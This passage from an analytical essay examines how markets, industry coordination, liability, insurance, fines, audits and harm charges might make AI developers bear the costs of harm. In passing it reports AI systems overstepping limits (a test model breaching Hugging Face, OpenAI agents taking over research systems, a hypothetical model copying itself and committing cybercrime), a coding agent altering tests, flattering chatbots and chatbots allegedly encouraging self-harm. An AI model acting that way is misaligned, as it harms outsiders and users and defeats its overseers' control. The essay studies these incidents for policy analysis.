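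The evidence about investors is clearer. Whatever they thought of the three break-ins, they kept funding Anthropic after it admitted them. Dubach reports that investors valued the company at 183 billion dollars in September 2025 and 380 billion in February 2026. It listed its shares on 19 November, less than four months after the admission, and raised 81.3 billion dollars in the largest such sale in history, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

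Investors did not punish Anthropic for its caution. Its shares rose about 7% on the day Amodei announced the training delay. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise can't measure what investors thought of the delay. Some traders seem to have reacted instead to a part of his essay where he mentioned that Claude had helped Anthropic replace outside software with its own. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell, Mynavi News reported.

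One episode suggests that some consumers respond to a company's principles. Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the days after the company refused demands from the Pentagon, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, relaying a report by Axios. Those demands would not have affected most of the people who downloaded the app. But downloading an app takes almost no effort, and the dispute was public and easy to follow. A fault in a training environment is unlikely to affect downloads either way.

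The breach of Hugging Face was very public, but a business customer could still reasonably conclude that it had nothing to fear. The victim was another company, and the model that caused the harm was not for sale and ran without the safeguards that customers get. Amodei called the economic damage minimal. Customers did not visibly leave, which is what the externality argument would lead us to expect, but the incident was also too mild to show what they would do after a serious one.

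### Whether one company can hold back alone

In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging the American government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the people building AI generally believe that a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone". Some of Anthropic's senior leaders also signed the petition. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic AI Pause Sparks Alarm as Claude Team Warns Risks Could Spiral* reported that the company had already said in June that one company could not manage the risk by itself.

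*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) made the same case in September and proposed three steps. First, each company would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development. Finally, governments would seek an agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take without slowing down. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would do the same.

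Amodei, who runs one of the competing companies, wrote that commercial incentives could spur a "race to the bottom", and that coordination would give developers time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage. His view is close to the assumptions of the race models. It isn't neutral evidence, because a company that wants to slow down has an interest in slowing its rivals too. But it would be odd for a chief executive to claim that the market pushes his own company towards danger if he thought it pushed the company towards safety.

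The November delay shows roughly how much of its lead a developer can lose by acting alone. A six-week delay uses up almost half of a three-month lead, and it puts a developer with a one-month lead behind its nearest rival. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reported that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Google said the last of them ranked first on an independent index of coding agents. Nobody can tell yet how many customers Anthropic will lose by starting its next model later.

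A single company may still influence the others. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "race to the top". When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates have said this, and that customers or the media sometimes have the same effect.

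This is a market force that works through the labour market. Engineers may care about people who will never buy the product, and a developer can't easily replace its best engineers, so their wishes can make it take account of harm that its customers ignore. The researcher in Grace's example had little power because the company could replace her, but a group of scarce researchers who all prefer a careful employer has much more power.

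The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that this goes far enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he suspects that some candidates praise a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He also thinks Anthropic's safety standard is far too low, so a race towards it would not solve the problem. He reports that the evaluators have not received the full access the companies promised. Providing it turned out to be expensive and inconvenient, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

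The evaluators matter because an agreement to slow down requires each company to know that its rivals are keeping to it. Rivals can easily confirm that a product has been delayed, but a company could keep training in private. Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, endorsed Amodei's proposal but said that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That kind of slowdown would protect outsiders from products but not from tests like the one that led to the incident involving Hugging Face.

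Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support, and governments have been reluctant. President Trump rejected a slowdown soon after the September essay, and Chinese state media called it an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A voluntary accord that the White House arranged later that month covers the evaluators but can't force anyone to slow down. By November, Amodei was asking Congress for a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic had begun trying a 14-day wait on its own.

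Some critics don't regard this as a plea for restraint. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argued in a reply quoted by Freedom Bunker that rules for the most advanced developers would favor companies that can afford many lawyers and would keep newcomers out. The physicist Max Tegmark, by contrast, told Axios that the race might not have escalated if the companies had pushed earlier to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

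### What moved the companies to hold back

Self-protection explains more of this restraint than the companies emphasise in public. One of the two main reasons for Anthropic's November delay was to secure its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without paying for its development. A company would guard its weights even if it cared only about itself, although a stolen model could also do great harm to other people. OpenAI had an equally good self-interested reason to strengthen its research systems after its own agents took over part of them.

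The role of the share listing is harder to judge. The Indian Express noted in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* that Amodei's September essay appeared while his company was preparing to go public, and Alberto lists marketing among the possible readings of the essay. A reputation for care may attract investors. But Anthropic described the training delay in its filing as a risk that could cost it money, several weeks before Amodei presented the delay to the public as an example to follow. It therefore seems less likely that the delay was advertising.

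Fear of regulators probably played some part in OpenAI's behaviour, since Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. That fear explains Anthropic's behaviour less well. A company that mainly wanted to avoid regulation would not ask for laws that let officials block its training runs, unless it expected those laws to hurt its competitors more, as Le Pogam suspects.

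Staff pressure is hard to separate from conscience, because many of the people who run these companies share their employees' worries. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, but he is the main source for that claim and doesn't say how much it has given up in total. The best evidence for the claim is the delay to Mythos, which began months before the summer's incidents. If Amodei's estimate is right, the company lost a good part of its advantage through the delay.

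Anthropic's decision in February to discard three days of training is a smaller piece of evidence. No customer had complained and no journalist was watching, and if the company had kept the faulty version, outsiders might never have learned what caused the fault. But the company lost only three days of training, and paying customers would have disliked the fault, so it had a commercial reason to fix it.

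## Whether liability, insurance and regulation make companies pay for diffuse harm

The companies that held back in 2026 chose for themselves when to stop and for how long. The law could leave less to their choice by making deployers bear a larger share, s, of the harm they cause. Lawsuits, insurance and regulation can all do this, but they work much better for a few large losses than for many small ones.

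### Harm larger than the company

A court can't collect money that a company doesn't have. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses judgment-proof people and firms, meaning those that can't pay for all the harm they might cause. Someone with 30,000 dollars who causes 100,000 dollars of harm loses 30,000, the same as if the harm had been 30,000, so the other 70,000 gives them no reason to be careful.

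*AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a policy researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, applying this to AI. Ball imagined a criminal using a model released by Anthropic for a cyberattack that did $5 trillion of damage. He put Anthropic's value at $800 billion, so even if the courts took everything, the company could pay for only 16% of the damage. Ball concluded that companies have "little incentive" to avoid such disasters if prevention costs them money now.

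Baker thinks this understates the incentive. If the attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance, preventing it is worth $500 million to society. He assumes the company would go bankrupt after losing $400 billion, because much of its value is goodwill, so prevention is worth $40 million to the company. In his model, the company would spend $13.3 million on safety, while the best amount for society would be $35.2 million. The lower spending leaves about $109 million of expected harm, compared with $8.7 million at the higher level.

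Shavell's model gives the general form of the problem. If care costs x and the chance of an accident is then p(x), society does best when

x + p(x) × H

is as small as possible. A company with assets A, smaller than H, minimises x + p(x) × A instead, so it takes too little care. It may also take on risky work that it would refuse if it had to pay for all the harm.

The size of the problem depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. The table uses a hypothetical company worth $800 billion that could spend $100 million to cut the chance of a $5 trillion disaster from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, and assumes that the law requires this precaution.

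| Rule | Expected payment without the precaution | Expected payment with it | Saving to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $160 million | $80 million | $80 million |
| Negligence | $160 million | $0 | $160 million |

The precaution would save society 500 million dollars, but the company would take it only under the negligence rule. That advantage disappears if victims can't prove that the precaution was missing. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for a strict liability law, argues that proving negligence is an impossible burden when the important decisions are hidden inside a few laboratories. Another weakness of the negligence rule is that a company that takes the required care pays nothing for the harm that still occurs, so it can deploy too many systems even if it takes proper care with each one.

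Contracts can make the problem worse by moving liability to firms that can't pay. The Future of Life Institute says developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller businesses. In Tsoy's model, moving liability between firms need not change how much safety work they do, but this result assumes they can all pay. If an app maker with $2 million accepts responsibility for $50 million of harm, $48 million of that harm goes uncompensated.

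Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal to make the other leading developers pay any damages that the company responsible for a disaster can't. Each developer would then have a reason to share its alignment methods with its rivals and to press them to be careful. The responsible company would still lose no more than it owned, so the extra pressure would have to come from its competitors. Victims would also recover more of the shortfall, which an article in Lawfare notes they otherwise absorb. The article compares the possible scale of the harm to Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage.

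The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed making companies pay before a catastrophe happens, by awarding extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophic. If one in 1,000 accidents of a certain kind would cost $4.2 trillion more than the company could pay, each of the others would carry about $4.2 billion in extra damages, which a company worth $800 billion could pay. But a court would need some basis for the one-in-1,000 estimate, and there may be no smaller accidents before the large one.

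### Why diffuse harm rarely reaches a court

Even a company that can pay for all the harm it causes may never face a claim. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, compare injurers who can't pay with injurers whom nobody identifies. Both expect to escape part of the cost, so both may take less care. In the 2024 AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil says that lawsuits work well for concentrated harm, such as a driver hitting a pedestrian, but he thinks a tax may work better for pollution, which harms many people.

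Most claims for diffuse harm would be too small to justify a lawyer's fee. A class action can combine them, but the claimants still have to prove what caused their losses.

In most civil cases, plaintiffs have to show that the defendant more likely than not caused their harm. If 100,000 people a year would develop some illness anyway and a popular chatbot raises the number to 120,000, the chance that it caused any particular patient's illness is only one in six. Without other evidence, all 120,000 patients would lose and the company would pay nothing, even though its chatbot caused 20,000 cases. If the number had risen to 250,000, the chance would be 60%, and all the patients could win, including the 100,000 who would have fallen ill anyway. The rule can therefore make a company pay too much for a large effect and nothing for a small one, and diffuse harm consists mostly of small effects.

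Some losses have no individual victim who can sue for damages. Examples include a decline in public trust in the news and angrier politics.

Public officials can sometimes sue where individuals can't. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight American state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Many of the accusations resemble those that Meta settled with the states in August. Such cases don't depend on millions of users each finding a lawyer, but officials still have to show that the company broke a particular law.

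### The lawsuits over chatbots

The families of chatbot users have mostly sued over a single death or injury. In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed his misuse of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more lawsuits on 16 October 2026. In one of them, the parents of 15-year-old Mathias Habib seek damages and restrictions on children's access to ChatGPT until an independent party has verified its safety, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026).

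Another case concerns Wan Bowen, a 31-year-old woman with epilepsy who died in February 2026. Her parents allege that GPT-4o gave her a schedule for stopping her medication within about 25 days and at times encouraged her not to tell her doctors. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said the model was no longer available. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* reported that no court had yet ruled on the allegations.

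In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go forward. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle that case and several others. A settlement compensates the family but doesn't decide whether the product was defective, so other developers learn little about what the law requires of them.

Some of the plaintiffs never used the product. The Hindustan Times lists a lawsuit by the widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University. Her lawyers cite the accused gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. Liability can therefore protect people who don't use the product when the harm is concentrated. Chatbots also leave better evidence than social media feeds do. Reporters who read Wan's chat history found that she had expressed concern about reducing her medication at least 158 times.

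Fifty judgments of 20 million dollars each would cost a company 1 billion dollars. The risk of such a bill could justify spending a great deal on how a chatbot responds to people in crisis. But the company would be liable only for harm that a family noticed, linked to the chatbot and took to court. A woman whose boyfriend never apologized to her because a chatbot flattered him has no case.

### The European rules from December 2026

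The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will make some claims easier to win. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. The maker can also be liable for defects caused by its later updates.

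The directive also reduces the problem of hidden evidence. A court can order a company to disclose what it knows, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

These rules cover death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. They leave out purely financial losses, breaches of privacy and discrimination, although other laws may cover those. The directive would give no claim to the job applicants rejected by Ted's biased screening system, or to people affected by the polarisation that Mark's model increased. It makes companies bear more of the harm they cause mainly when that harm is a medically documentable injury or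 damage to property.

### Whether liability adds to market pressure

Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell have argued that product liability may not be worth its cost for widely sold products. If customers already avoid dangerous products and regulators already set standards, the threat of lawsuits adds little safety. They also estimate that each dollar paid to a victim costs about another dollar in legal and administrative expenses. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) finds more mixed results in economic models. In most of them, liability helps make products safer, especially when customers can't see how safe a product is.

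The argument that market pressure and regulation can substitute for liability has some force for AI products whose faults customers can see. A business that finds its coding agent altering tests can complain or change supplier, and a lawsuit might add only legal fees. The argument has less force for flattery, which customers often like, or for faults too rare for any customer to compare products by. Regulation is also still a weak substitute, because it is much newer for AI than for cars or aircraft.

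LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that the argument hardly applies to outsiders, because they have no market leverage over the seller. Trout likewise finds that liability matters more for accidents that hurt outsiders than for those that hurt customers. One of his examples is an AI model that, during testing, copies itself to other servers and commits serious cybercrimes. The breach of Hugging Face was a milder accident of this kind.

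### What insurers can and can't correct

Insurance can turn a remote liability into an annual expense. If a developer had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing 5 trillion dollars of harm, full cover would cost at least 500 million dollars a year. If insurers charged careful developers less, developers would have a reason to reduce the risk now.

A company in Ball's position would not buy this cover voluntarily. Without insurance, it can lose at most 800 billion dollars, so its expected loss is 80 million a year. The other 420 million of the premium would protect victims from its bankruptcy and do nothing for the company. Governments can make insurance compulsory, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that this tends to make companies more careful only if insurers can observe how careful they are. Otherwise it tends to make them less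 careful, because someone else pays for their accidents.

Texas provides some evidence that such a requirement can work. The economist Judson Boomhower studied a rule that required oil and gas producers to insure against environmental liability, which made it harder for them to escape that liability through bankruptcy. Many small producers with poor environmental records left the industry, and the small firms that remained did less damage but also produced less oil.

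Trout uses such cases to work out when insurers make an industry safer. Something must be stopping companies from taking enough care, such as limited assets, competition or overconfidence, and insurers must be able to correct it. They might inspect a company, vary its premiums or leave it to pay the first part of each loss. They might also fund safety research that no single company would pay for, as American car insurers did when they set up an institute to test how well vehicles protect people in crashes. But insurers have also underpriced risks to win customers and encouraged companies to fill in checklists or hide information.

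Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than customers. He recommends requiring the few leading developers to carry insurance for only these accidents, ideally through a single specialised insurer that they jointly own. A developer could not insure itself through its own subsidiary. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the company did not fund the research.

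An insurer could check whether a developer had switched on its monitoring or isolated its test machines, both of which would have mattered in July 2026. It would find it harder to detect a hidden fault in the model, since Anthropic's own audits missed serious misalignment. An insurer that can check only security precautions may reward companies that have good security but an unsafe model.

Ordinary insurers have been moving to exclude AI risks from their policies. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies. AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at the time. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. Where such exclusions apply, a developer with billions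 in assets bears more of its own losses, which may make it more careful, but a small app maker may just go bankrupt.

The largest losses could exceed what the whole market can absorb. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Investors would demand higher interest from developers they thought dangerous. But all the catastrophe bonds in existence in 2025 totaled roughly $50–60 billion, about 1% of the damage in Ball's example.

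Insurance does almost nothing about diffuse harm. If nobody can sue a company for making a billion people slightly worse at judging what is true, the company has no liability for that harm to insure, and its premium would not rise if the harm doubled.

### Fines compared with the gain from an early release

A regulator can act without waiting for a victim to sue. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission fine the developer of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or up to 15 million euros if that turnover is below 500 million euros.

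A developer with a turnover of 40 billion euros could face a fine of up to 1.2 billion euros. The profit at stake and the chance of being fined determine whether that would deter it from skipping a required safety assessment to release a model early. The table assumes that the Commission would impose the maximum fine.

| Extra profit from early release | Chance of a fine needed to deter the company |
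|---|---|
| €100 million | 8% |
| €300 million | 25% |
| €900 million | 75% |
| €1.5 billion | Even certainty is not enough |

If an early release would bring in 1.5 billion euros, the company can treat the fine as a business expense. The fine's upper limit is also the same whether the harm to outsiders is 10 million euros or 100 billion. Even a much larger maximum wouldn't solve the problem for the worst disasters, because a company can't pay a regulator more than it has. Pommey (2026) studies how best to divide penalties within a firm whose members can't pay them in full.

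The Commission's power to restrict a model or have it withdrawn may matter more than the fine. If a quarter of the developer's turnover comes from Europe, withdrawal would put 10 billion euros of sales a year at risk. The Commission can also use this power against diffuse harm if the law requires the company to assess that harm. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but a regulator would find a slow decline in public trust much harder to prove than a missing safety report.

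### Audits and the White House accord

Liability and fines give a company a reason to look for faults, but they can also make it afraid to find them, because discovering a fault creates evidence for a future plaintiff. Ramakrishnan (2026) calls liability alone inadequate and "in certain respects perverse" as a way to govern the most advanced AI, because society relies so heavily on developers to discover the risks. He wants governments or neutral outside experts to check that developers are investigating properly.

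In May 2026 OpenAI withdrew its support for an Illinois bill that would have given AI companies broad protection from liability, and instead endorsed mandatory third-party safety audits. It had never before supported such audits in state legislation, according to X-Risk Daily's *OpenAI reverses course, backs mandatory third-party AI safety audits in Illinois* (2026). Illinois later enacted an audit requirement.

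The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 also provides for an external auditor, internal controls and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A company that broke its promise would risk its reputation, but only if customers, staff or officials found out and cared.

An audit makes a company bear more of the harm it causes only if a regulator or a court acts on the findings. Its effect on diffuse harm also depends on what the auditors measure. For example, an auditor who checks whether a model could help someone build a weapon will not notice that the model makes people less willing to apologise.

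Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, doubts that auditors paid by the companies they assess would be independent, and compares them to credit-rating agencies. He adds that auditors need licences, access to private systems and the power to revoke certificates, so a scheme that looks like a market still depends on strong government enforcement.

Some proposals offer companies less liability in return for an audit. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse if they opt into certification by a government-authorised private body. This could be worthwhile where lawsuits would have recovered little anyway, but a certified developer would have less reason to prevent misuse that the certifier doesn't test for. The proposal also mainly addresses misuse, rather than systems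 that pursue something their developers never intended.

### Charging for expected harm

A government could instead charge the company before anything goes wrong. The charge would equal the expected harm that the company doesn't already bear:

charge = (1 − s) × Δp × H.

In the worked case at the start, deployment adds a 1% risk of 100 billion dollars of harm, an expected harm of 1 billion. If lost sales, damages and fines would cost the company 3.5% of the harm, its expected loss is already 35 million dollars. The charge would be the remaining 965 million, and a company that stood to gain 50 million from the release would cancel it.

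Such a charge avoids several problems with lawsuits. The company pays while it still has money, no victim has to prove anything, and harm counts equally whether it falls on one person or is spread across a billion. The charge could still stop some useful releases, because a company keeps only part of the benefit its product creates. A government could correct that with a smaller charge or a subsidy, but it would then have to estimate the benefit as well as the harm.

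The serious difficulty is estimating Δp × H. If the true risk is 1% and officials put it at 0.01%, the charge falls to less than 10 million dollars and the company goes ahead. If they put it at 10%, the charge is almost 10 billion and would stop systems that are well worth having. There is no agreed method for estimating the chance that a new model will cause a kind of disaster that has never happened. Pinter's charge on AI capacity also depends on data that nobody has collected. Amodei mentions the more general argument that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated economic trade-offs, so their rules can be both ineffective and burdensome.

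Diffuse harm is easier to estimate when it happens often. A regulator could give some volunteers a more flattering version of a chatbot and others a less flattering one, then compare how they fared over a year. If the results implied that the more flattering version did 2 dollars of harm a year per user, including harm to the people around them, the charge for 500 million users would be 1 billion dollars a year. No court could collect that sum through separate lawsuits. Officials would still have to put a price on harms such as a damaged friendship, and the trial would miss effects that appear only when most of society uses the product. A rough charge of this kind might still be a better start than one based on the chance of human extinction.

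### Slower adoption and protection for large companies

Making companies pay for more of the harm also hurts people who have done nothing wrong when it delays useful systems. If an AI system would bring society 10 billion dollars of benefits a year, a six-month delay for safety checks costs society 5 billion. If the system could cause a loss of 100 billion, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of that loss by more than 5 percentage points. If the possible loss were 5 trillion, a reduction of more than 0.1 percentage points would justify the same delay. Rules that treat both systems alike will be too strict for the first or too weak for the second.

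Fixed compliance costs favour large companies. A $20 million audit is 0.05% of revenue for a developer that brings in $40 billion, but 20% for one that brings in $100 million. Compulsory insurance has a similar effect, and Shavell warns that it can keep people with few assets out of an activity even when their participation would be worthwhile. A government could limit this effect by applying the strictest rules only to the most capable models, whose developers have to be rich anyway. But a small company that adapts a powerful model may be able to do as much harm as the company that built it.

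Having fewer competitors could make a race between developers less dangerous, as it usually does in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, but it could also leave customers without another supplier to switch to after a failure, as airlines found with Boeing.

Stout also worries that routing everything through a few licensed auditors could slow the spread of AI systems that defend against other AI. Hospitals and small businesses need these systems to detect attacks as they happen. He would prefer clear rules against specific kinds of misuse and closer monitoring of who can use the most sensitive capabilities. These measures would leave most products alone, but they would do little about a system that harms people while its customers use it exactly as intended.
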